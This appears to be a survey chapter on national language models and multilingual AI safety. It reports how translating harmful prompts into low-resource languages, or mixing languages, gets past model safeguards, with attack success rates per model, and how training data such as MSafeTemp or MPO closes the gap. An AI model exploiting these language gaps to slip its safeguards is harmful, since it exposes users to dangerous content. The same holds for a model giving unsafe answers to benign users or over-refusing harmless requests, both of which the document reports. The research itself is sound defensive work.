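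*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), that the aim is to offer a trustworthy model to build on rather than to compete with private companies' best models.

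### India: Sarvam, BharatGen and BhashaKritika

India has both public and private projects. BharatGen, a government-funded group of universities led by IIT Bombay, develops the Param models. In 2025, the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model with subsidized computing. Krutrim is a private company started by the founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola.

Regional and national models all face a shortage of text. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, report in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) that FineWeb, a large public web collection, has more than 14 trillion English words, while its multilingual counterpart has about 11 billion in Hindi. Their survey of Indian text collections lists 2 trillion tokens of Indian-language data for Sarvam's first model and 2.6 trillion for BharatGen's Param-2. Neither collection is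 public, so outsiders can't check what is in it.

Krutrim responded to the shortage by generating text. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. It is pretraining data rather than alignment data, but it affects what a model knows about India before alignment begins. The table shows where the text came from.

| Method | Tokens kept (billions) | Share |
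|---|---|---|
| New text based on English documents | 382.9 | 70.5% |
| New text based on Indian-language documents | 62.9 | 11.6% |
| Translation of an English synthetic corpus | 55.3 | 10.2% |
| Text based on imagined Indian personas | 37.2 | 6.9% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 4.8 | 0.9% |
| Text on Indian topics missing from the rest | 0.1 | 0.02% |

The team trained a classifier to find pages about India for some of the English documents, but about four fifths of the corpus still began as English text. The generators were Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Krutrim's own model, and human raters chose which to use for each language. For Oriya, the team used only Llama.

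Automatic checks for language, repetition, fluency and overall quality removed less than 3 percent of the text. The quality check was trained on labels from Google's Gemini. The low rejection rate could mean that the text was good or that the checks were lenient. Manoj and colleagues also tested for stereotypes about gender, caste, race, religion and region, using lists of 18 to 20 words per language. A test made for American users would probably miss some biases, such as those about caste.

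NVIDIA and AI4Bharat went further with translation, releasing 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, all translated from English documents. They acknowledge that neither translation nor generation guarantees representative coverage of a culture.

### Do Indian models fit India better?

A model can be fluent in a language and still get its speakers' culture wrong. One Arabic model associated prayer with drinking alcohol. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether models made for India do better. They compared six Indian models, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, with six global models such as Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o.

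The first test used ten questions from the World Values Survey that place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. No model was close to India on both axes. With plain English prompts, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the Indian models were.

The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The researchers measured how similar a model's answers were to each country's, then divided the difference between the two similarities by the largest tilt possible on that question. Suppose a model's similarity is 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.6. The difference is −0.1 and the largest possible tilt is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the result is −0.25, a 25 percent tilt toward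 the United States. Sarvam-M tilted 22 percent toward the United States, more than Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built on. No model tilted significantly toward India with plain prompts.

The other two tests covered practices. One asked 46 factual questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones. The table compares four Indian models with the global models they were built from.

| Indian model | Built from | Indian questions, before → after (%) | American questions, before → after (%) |
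|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra | Llama 2 | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Airavata | Llama 2 | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Aryabhatta | Gemma | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral 3.1 | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

In the last test, the models judged whether behaviour in a short scene, such as passing the salt with the left hand, was acceptable. When the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M got 35 percent of the Indian scenes right, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, while Mistral got 61 percent.

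In one study, 115 Indian participants wrote short texts about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, an Indian model, and some with no help. Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer to the unaided texts than those written with GPT-4o were. Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a food or a public figure was non-Indian 92 percent of the time. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian produced Indian foods and festivals, but with the same stock phrases about spices that "tell a story".

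This is the best direct evidence on whether national models deliver what their supporters promise, but it has limits. The models are small and several are old. The factual test had only 46 Indian questions, so Sarvam-M's two-point drop amounts to about one question, however often the researchers repeated each one. Some of the decline may also be a loss of general skill, since the researchers counted badly formatted answers as wrong and Gajendra got worse on American questions too. Sarvam-M's fall on Indian scenes is harder to dismiss, because the model improved slightly on American ones.

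Matching national opinion is also a debatable goal. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 53 percent of Indians said somewhat or very good. Sarvam-M put 98 percent of its probability on "very bad", the answer that 63 percent of Americans gave. On the test, this counts as a failure to represent India, but a government or company might well prefer the model's answer.

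Agarwal and colleagues think the cause is the data. Models are pretrained on web text written mostly by Western users, and the Indian datasets added later are small or translated from English. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra all used machine-translated English instructions. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the data. Krutrim-2, which its developers seem to have pretrained in India, also leaned toward the United States.

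Indian developers broadly agree that they need more pretraining data, and BhashaKritika and the NVIDIA corpus are both meant to supply it. But if Agarwal and colleagues are right, trillions of tokens of translated English will improve a model's Hindi without making its outlook more Indian. They recommend text that local people wrote in their own languages, which is the hardest kind to get.

SEA-LION's results seem more hopeful. Its larger model improved on cultural tests in all seven languages, although much of its added pretraining text was also instructions, reasoning and translation. But these tests mostly measure knowledge, and the most consistent problems in the Indian study were in values and opinions. Regional training may be better at teaching a model about a culture than at changing the views it expresses.

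### Who stops a government from writing its own line?

A government that controls alignment data can use them to promote its own views. China has done this openly. Its rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard for applying these rules requires developers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, covering risks such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. Developers must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

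The format is the same as in ordinary safety training, with harmful prompts, harmless look-alikes and a limit on over-refusal, but the definition of harmful content differs. Every national model needs such a definition, and a democratic government could also be tempted to include criticism of its own policies.

In response, Xu and colleagues on the Swiss team release the model's weights, data, code and recipes, and describe the principles behind it as "published documents rather than internal policy". Hernández-Cano and colleagues also plan to let other institutions and the public help revise the charter. Critics can check the preference pairs for political bias, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove a rule they object to, including its refusals.

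Publishing a model's alignment data makes a government's influence easier to find but doesn't prevent it, and the builder may not be willing to publish. China's standard is public, but the question banks that companies build to meet it generally are not. Private companies' models raise the same problem, since few of these companies publish their alignment data and users can't vote them out.

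## How much weaker safety is outside English

The case for collecting safety data in many languages depends partly on how poorly English safety training protects people who write in other languages. In the first widely cited measurement, from 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages, and GPT-4 answered 79 percent of them unsafely, according to a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet and colleagues. The figure was below 15 percent in high-resource languages and under 1 percent in English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). A prompt counted toward the 79 percent if it got an unsafe answer in any of the low-resource languages tried, so the rate in a single language was lower.

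### What has changed since 2023

Translating harmful prompts is now much less likely to jailbreak a model on its own. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), researchers gave several models harmful prompts from MultiJail in four low-resource languages and read every answer themselves. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10 percent of the prompts (17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Kiswahili). Every model was safest in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

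*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar remaining gap for Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3 percent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper attributes the drop from the 79 percent of 2023 to later safety training. The comparison is loose because the models, prompts and counting methods differ.

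Some strong models show no gap. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where 1 is a perfect safety score, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and on the full test, which covers English and three other languages. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full test than in English. The full-test score understates the gap because it includes the English prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the full test, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages.

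Some models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail's ten languages on 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times each. English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61. xAI's Grok models answered 22.0 percent of the prompts unsafely in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. The 22 results aren't fully independent, because a configuration is a model with particular settings for randomness, and all 16 Grok configurations are among them. So are all four from DeepSeek, whose unsafe rate was only about 3 percent overall, so it could differ little between languages. Among open models, Neuwinger and colleagues found that translated prompts got past the safeguards of several 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals, but Llama failed most often in English.

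### Ten models in 79 languages

The widest measurement is *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026), which tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. On average, between 21.9 and 44.4 percent of requests that got a safe answer in English got an unsafe one after translation.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study. The company took English prompts from existing test sets, translated them with commercial systems, had people check a sample, and used an automated grader on about 210,000 answers. That is about 270 prompts per model and language. Welo Data sells multilingual data, so it has a commercial interest in finding a large gap. The paper dates from December 2025, so the models it covers are older than today's strongest.

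Migone counts only requests that a model handled safely in English, to separate the effect of translation from the model's general tendency to answer unsafely. Suppose two models each get 200 harmful prompts. Model A answers 10 unsafely in English and 50 (25 percent) in Zulu. Model B answers 80 unsafely in English and 90 (45 percent) in Zulu. Most of B's unsafe Zulu answers are to prompts that it also fails in English, so translation did not cause them. If 44 of the 190 prompts that A handled safely in English fail in Zulu, its bypass rate is 23 percent. If 24 of B's 120 fail, its rate is 20 percent, slightly lower than A's.

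The bypass rate counts only changes for the worse, and models' answers vary from one run to the next. If a model answered any harmful prompt unsafely one time in ten, whatever the language, it would have no language gap, yet about 10 percent of the prompts it handled safely in English would fail after translation. Some of Migone's 21.9 to 44.4 percent may be this run-to-run variation.

Evaluators also have to choose which prompts count as handled safely in English. They could grade each model on the prompts that it handled safely itself, or grade all ten on the prompts that every model handled safely. The first rule gives a safer model a harder test, because its test keeps difficult prompts that a less safe model failed in English and is not graded on. Migone compared three such rules, all estimating the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank although their answers stayed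 the same. The range for the group is therefore more reliable than any one model's rank.

Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90 percent higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Migone warns that this difference is confounded with how often the machine translation failed. A garbled prompt may no longer look harmful, so the model answers it, and a grader working from the English original can mark the reply as unsafe. A badly garbled prompt may instead produce a useless reply, which counts as safe. The effect of language family varied between models, and that variation remained after every control Migone applied, so garbled text is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

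### Safe answers and failures to understand

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts created for each country instead of translated from English. Models drafted them in the local language, and two native speakers per country chose the best. Each of the ten countries has 450 attacks and 100 everyday scenarios, for a total of 5,500 cases. One attack topic is fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many Korean tenants pay instead of rent. In one everyday scenario, a Turkish user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The model passes if it points out the problem.

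The team tested ten global models and 27 models made for particular countries. The table shows some of the global ones.

| Model | Attacks that worked, US (%) | Attacks that worked, UAE (%) | Attacks that worked, average of ten countries (%) | Cultural problems noticed, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 4.0 | 21.1 | 5.9 | 72.7 |
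| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 40.4 | 18.1 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 26.2 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 78.4 | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 63.8 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

These rates are high partly because Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on a trial model. The attacks also differ from country to country, so the gap between the United States and the UAE reflects differences in language, local knowledge and prompt difficulty. Grok, which Zhang and colleagues found least safe in English, did best here on the American prompts. The two teams tested different versions of Grok, but the contrast shows that the direction of the gap can depend on the test.

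Models that were better at resisting attacks were not reliably better at noticing cultural problems. The two abilities were positively correlated across all ten global models, but mostly because of three open models. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was weak enough to be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most cultural problems, yet 43 percent of the attacks on it worked. When Choi and colleagues asked directly about the same taboos, the global models recognized 83.2 percent of them, compared with 49.9 percent when the taboo was a detail in a larger request. This suggests that the models often knew a norm but did not apply it unprompted.

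An attack can end in an unsafe answer, a real refusal, or a reply that is irrelevant or incoherent. The attack success rate treats the last two as equally safe. Across the 27 country-specific models, those with lower attack success tended to give more irrelevant replies, with a correlation of −0.81. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly arithmetic, because the three shares add up to 100 percent. But they also found that four of seven local models with attack success below 35 percent gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. Attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, worked only 8.0 percent of the time. By this measure it looks far safer than GPT-5.4, but it scored near chance on a test of general knowledge.

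Choi and colleagues studied ten fairly well-resourced languages, and the problem is probably worse in smaller ones. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), human raters labelled six models' answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Most of the models refused fewer harmful requests in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English and gave more unsafe answers. Many of the answers that still looked safe had failed to engage with the request. In Pidgin, which is closer to English than Yoruba is, prompts that invited cultural stereotypes drew unsafe answers most often.

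Automatic checks can miss a model's failure to understand a prompt. *Minionese* (2026), a test in 18 languages, discards replies that are in the wrong language, contain broken characters or are very short, but a fluent reply about something else would pass. Incomprehension doesn't explain every surprising result, though. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in Grok's safe answers and found it in only 2.2 percent of cases, too few to account for Grok's better results outside English.

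### Why protection weakens

An unsafe answer in Javanese could come from a weak model, a hard prompt, a language the model handles poorly, or a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with a method from educational testing. It subtracts the prompt's difficulty from the model's robustness and uses a standard curve to convert the difference into the chance of a safe answer. If the robustness is 2 and the difficulty in English is 0, the chance is 88 percent. If Javanese adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt and another 1.5 to this one, the difference falls to 0 and the chance to 50 percent.

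Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in that prompt-specific part, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases. Prompts about physical harms such as theft and weapons were more likely than others to become harder for models to refuse. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between runs.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The team worked with small open models and measured how much of the English pattern for harmful prompts carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

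1. They averaged the hidden states of harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. Earlier research links the resulting direction to refusal.
2. They calculated the same difference for prompts in each African language.
3. They multiplied the two lists number by number, added up the products, and divided by the result of multiplying the English list by itself. The answer is the share of the English signal that remains.

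With only two numbers per list, the English difference might be (4, 0) and the Hausa one (0.2, 3). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.8. Doing the same with the English list and itself gives 16, so 5 percent of the signal remains in Hausa. The harmful Hausa prompts shift the model's state, but in a different direction from the English ones.

The team reports that, across three models and four languages, less than 10 percent of the English signal remained in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the share was negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 percent. Rewriting the prompts with local details made little difference to these shares.

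The proposed explanation is that English safety training ties refusal to an internal signal that harmful prompts in these languages barely activate. The evidence is correlational. Oppong and colleagues measured hidden states but did not compare them with the models' answers, so a model might refuse in Hausa through some other mechanism. If the signal controls refusal, Llama should be unusually safe in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* gives no sign of that, since Swahili tied with Bengali as the least safe of the five languages, though with only 8 unsafe answers out of 75. A stronger test would be to add the English signal to a model's hidden states while it reads harmful Hausa prompts and check whether it refuses more of them.

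*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the failure comes at a later stage, when models have recognized the harm but don't act on it. A model that already recognizes a harmful request in Hausa may need only examples of refusal, while one that doesn't may need much more training data in Hausa.

### Harm to people who mean none

Most tests imitate an attacker, who can pick whichever language works best, but someone who speaks only Hausa can't switch to English for better protection. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that when users had no harmful intent, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones.

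According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. These examples don't show how often this happens. The same model did almost perfectly on Neuwinger and colleagues' harmful prompts, but a test built from harmful requests can't detect dangerous answers to ordinary questions, such as whether a product is safe.

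Many people in Africa mix languages within a sentence, which can also weaken a model's safeguards. In one study that Lemofouet and colleagues review, mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 40 percent of the time. Another study found that training an aligned model on a new language can make it less safe, even if the new data are harmless. This may be one reason SEA-LION's safety scores fell in Indonesian and Filipino after regional training.

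### What would settle the size of the gap

Scoring is one obstacle to measuring the safety gap between English and other languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people rated 185 answers from a multilingual test and agreed almost perfectly. They settled on 15 unsafe answers, while the main model judge marked 20 as unsafe. Scores also depend on the language in which a judge reads the answers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o marked 46.6 percent of 163 Igbo answers as harmful when it read them in Igbo, and 57.1 percent when it read them in translation. That 10.5-point difference is larger than the entire gap that some recent studies report.

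A convincing study would have speakers of each language correct every prompt and check a sample of the scores. It would run each prompt several times and count failures to understand separately from refusals. It would also report where translation made responses safer as well as less safe, and include harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

Governments have some of the means to track the safety gap between English and other languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with public bodies from Japan, Kenya, France, the UK and elsewhere. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test safeguards against five kinds of harm. Repeating such a test on each major model and publishing the results for every language would show whether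 the gap is closing. Few researchers could do this alone. Even Mandarin, the second most studied language, has about a tenth as much safety research as English, according to *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025).

The tests would also have to be larger. As models improve, unsafe answers become rarer and differences between languages become harder to detect. MultiJail has 315 prompts in each language, but a tester who runs each prompt once needs roughly 1,100 to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 2 percent unsafe rate in English from a 4 percent rate in Hausa.

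## What kind of data closes the safety gap

Suppose a developer finds that a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili. The cheapest remedy is to add no Swahili answers and rely on what the model learned in English. Another is to translate English safety examples into Swahili. The most expensive is to collect examples of harms that Swahili speakers face, such as slurs against a local community. Researchers have tried all three, but with different models, tests and amounts of data, so the results are hard to compare directly.

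### Prompts that speakers wrote and labelled

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test, the Aya project's red-teaming study. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and mark each harm as global, meaning people anywhere would recognize it, or local. In one local prompt, a Filipino speaker asked why the Badjao should not get an education. Readers need some knowledge of the Philippines to see that this targets an indigenous group long left out of the school system. About a third of the 7,419 prompts are local, ranging from 19 percent in Arabic to 49 percent in Filipino.

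The team took 100 of these prompts per language, half global and half local, and had a model write variations. Two models answered each one, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This gave 5,457 preference pairs. The team mixed them with 30,000 pairs about ordinary requests and trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six of the languages, using SFT followed by DPO.

Harmful answers fell by 54.7 percent on a translated test. On ordinary requests, the trained model won 71 percent of comparisons with the original. On the speakers' own prompts, harmful answers fell most in Arabic, by 79.0 percent, and least in French, by 32.1 percent, though harmful answers to local prompts in French increased.

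To test whether reducing one kind of harm hinders reducing the other, the team also trained on each kind separately. The table gives the share of harmful answers after DPO. The figures for the original model are calculated from the reductions the team reports.

| Safety pairs in the training data | Local prompts (%) | Global prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
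| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on either global or local prompts reduced both kinds of harm, and local prompts worked best even against global harms. In the last row, adding global examples to local ones made the model less safe on both, which is odd and a reason for caution. With SFT alone, the three training sets gave results within two points of each other. GPT-4 also scored answers more leniently than people did, marking 14.4 percent of a sample of the trained model's answers as harmful, while human raters marked 30.5 percent. The large drop in harm after training is convincing, but the ranking of the three training sets is much less so.

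In a follow-up, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha (2024) reports that merging separately trained models generally balanced safety and general quality better than training one model on mixed data. Cohere later merged models this way for Tiny Aya.

### Reusing the English safety training

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one by subtracting the unsafe answer's average log-probability per token from the safe answer's. For Llama 3.1, this gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali, so a typical token of the safe answer was almost five times as probable as a token of the unsafe one in English, but only about 4 percent more probable in Bengali. The model failed on 9 percent of the prompts in English and 55 percent of the same prompts in Bengali.

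MPO trains the model to widen the gap in each target language until it matches the English gap for the same pair. The penalty is the squared difference between the two gaps. In the simplest setting, a gap of 0.04 against an English gap of 1.58 gives a penalty of 2.37, and widening it to 1.08 reduces the penalty to 0.25. A second penalty keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts close to what they were before MPO training.

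The method still needs answers in the target languages, although very few. Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages with Google Translate. On the harmful prompts of MultiJail, Llama's average failure rate fell from 31.9 to 6.0 percent, while ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered it only to 14.7 percent. Multilingual mathematics improved slightly and knowledge scores barely moved. The results depended heavily on the English signal. When the team used the Bengali gap as the target instead, the failure rate rose to 58.2 percent. Adding more pairs brought diminishing gains.

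Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained a model without written answers. They used two copies of the same model, a student and a frozen teacher. The student gets a harmful question in, say, Bengali. The teacher gets the Bengali question, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, as in SEA-LION's distillation. Tokens get more weight when the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs, and these tend to be the words that make an answer a refusal.

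Qin and colleagues trained on questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. Llama 3 8B's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2 to 2.0 percent. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5 to 4.1 percent. The model's multilingual mathematics score changed little, from 56.0 to 58.1 percent, whereas SFT on written answers cut it to 20.8 percent. They estimate that generating the answers would have cost $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference pairs.

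The method requires well-translated questions and a model that is already safe in English and can write the target language. After training, Qwen3 8B still failed on 63.8 percent of Swahili prompts, mostly because it couldn't produce valid replies. The failure rate combines the 57.1 percent of replies that were invalid and the 6.7 percent that were unsafe.

Some researchers change a model's internals without training. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one method that edits the small set of weights responsible for safe behaviour and another that transplants whole layers from a safer model. Both made models safer in low-resource languages. But when Qin and colleagues tried a different training-free method on Llama 3, the model's failure rate was 22.4 percent, no better than before.

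As Zhao and colleagues openly state, these methods assume that safety rules are universal and can therefore reasonably be carried from English to other languages. This assumption is plausible for bomb-making but doubtful for the Badjao prompt, because a teacher that doesn't recognize the insult in English can't pass that recognition on.

### How far English refusals carry

An even simpler approach is to train on English refusals alone and test the model in other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this with RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in 12 European languages. Models wrote the harmful questions, the refusals and the unsafe answers directly in each language. To isolate the effect of this data, they started from versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to rarely refuse requests. The table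 gives the share of unsafe answers after DPO.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 8B, 12 languages (%) | Llama 70B, 12 languages (%) | Llama 70B, Slovenian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 19.8 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

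Refusals learned in English transferred to other languages to a large extent, but unevenly. The larger model still answered a fifth of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5 percent of the Slovak ones unsafely. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is insufficient, and their results for the larger model support this. They also write that the balanced set of 12 languages was best for both models, but in their figures the smaller model did slightly better with English alone.

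But after English-only training, the smaller model's share of replies in the user's own language dropped by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak speaker would often get a refusal in English, which counts as safe but may be no use to them.

Transfer also depended on the source language. After training on Latvian pairs alone, the smaller model still gave unsafe answers to 35 percent of the English prompts. After training on English pairs alone, it gave unsafe answers to no more than 6.2 percent of the prompts in any of the 12 languages.

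The comparison is confounded because the English set was one-twelfth the size of the balanced one. A fairer test would spread the same 2,889 pairs across all the languages, about 240 in each. RefusEU also contains no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a model could score well by refusing too much.

### Harmful frames with local items: MSafeTemp

MSafeTemp, which Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026, is the largest attempt to combine translation with local content. To keep models from refusing the translation, the team removed the harmful part first:

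1. Gemma 4 finds the words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces each with a labelled slot. "Write a leaflet praising" a named terrorist group, for example, would become "Write a leaflet praising [extremist group]".
2. A judge model checks that the template still makes sense. Gemma then translates the frame, which is harmless by itself, and leaves the slot labels in English. Another check looks for lost meaning or misplaced slots, and the system repairs only the parts that failed.
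3. Gemma fills the slots in three ways. A generic harmful item carries the original request into the new language. A harmless item, such as a football club, produces a look-alike. A local item, such as an extremist movement in that country, makes the prompt specific to the culture.
4. The judge reads the finished prompts and discards those that have lost the intended harm, are not really harmless, or don't make sense.

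The local items come from a cultural card for each language, which lists groups, organizations, historical events and sensitive ideas. Gemma wrote the cards and Gemini checked them, while people reviewed only the few languages they knew.

This turned 2,500 English prompts into 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages. The team trained on four fifths of the original prompts and everything made from them, and kept the rest for testing. A separate test set grew from 200 prompts to about 216,000 in 60 languages.

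Local items fitted only 28 percent of the templates, and prompts containing them make up about 5 percent of the larger set. MSafeTemp therefore consists mostly of translated templates filled with generic items. Safety experts who between them spoke 11 of the languages rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit, but each language had only one or two raters.

The table shows how some open models did on the 60-language test before any training on the new data.

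| Model | Unsafe answers, English (%) | Unsafe answers, translated (%) | Unsafe answers, local items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Olmo, from the American non-profit Ai2, would rank as highly as GPT-OSS on an English test, but it answered about one in seven translated prompts unsafely. The strongest models had almost no safety gap.

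Local items lowered the unsafe rate for five of the seven models that the team compared on this test, but the team values them because they reveal different failures. When the wording stayed fixed and only the items changed, the two kinds of prompt drew unsafe answers about equally often, but often on different requests. Of every 100 requests that got an unsafe answer with at least one kind, about 42 did so with both, 32 only with generic items and 26 only with local ones.

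That figure would be stronger evidence for local knowledge if the team had compared it with a second set of generic items. Most unsafe answers came from templates that failed with only some items, so almost any change of item may expose new failures.

### What training on MSafeTemp changed

The team trained four instruction-tuned models on refusals, helpful answers to the look-alikes, and some general instruction data, then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own answers. The table shows each model before and after both steps. The first two columns are averages over the languages in the 60-language test.

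| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | School maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models gave unsafe answers less often. They improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others, so they did not just memorize refusals language by language. Over-refusal fell in both Apertus models, but Olmo went from refusing hardly any harmless prompts to refusing a fifth of them.

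All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in grade-school mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data and the heavy-handedness of SFT caused the loss. If they are right, better general data or gentler training could avoid much of it. The results for MPO and self-distillation are consistent with this, since both made models safer without hurting mathematics.

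The gains were also smaller on tests that the team did not build. On the Aya red-teaming prompts, Apertus-8B went from an already low 0.7 percent to 0.1 percent. On a multilingual toxicity test, it got slightly worse, from 4.7 to 5.8 percent, and so did Llama. The training and test prompts in MSafeTemp share a generator, a judge and a style, which may exaggerate the improvement in the table. The team trained on the whole mixture, so the improvement doesn't show that the local items in particular helped.

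### Evidence from safety filters

Developers of safety filters, which need to recognize harm but never have to write a refusal, have compared translated and local data more directly.

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, built a filter for the government of Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in everyday writing. Adding local comments that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil to the training data lowered the filter's scores, so the team dropped the translations. After reading them, the team suspected that GPT-4o mini had softened the abuse or missed the context. The filter's average F1 score was 80.3 when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both.

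The set-up partly explains the size of that difference. The filter is meant to judge Singaporean writing, and its final training set has 20,333 local comments but only 3,776 English texts. Still, the filter worked well in Chinese and Malay without any translated examples in those languages, though it remained weakest in Tamil.

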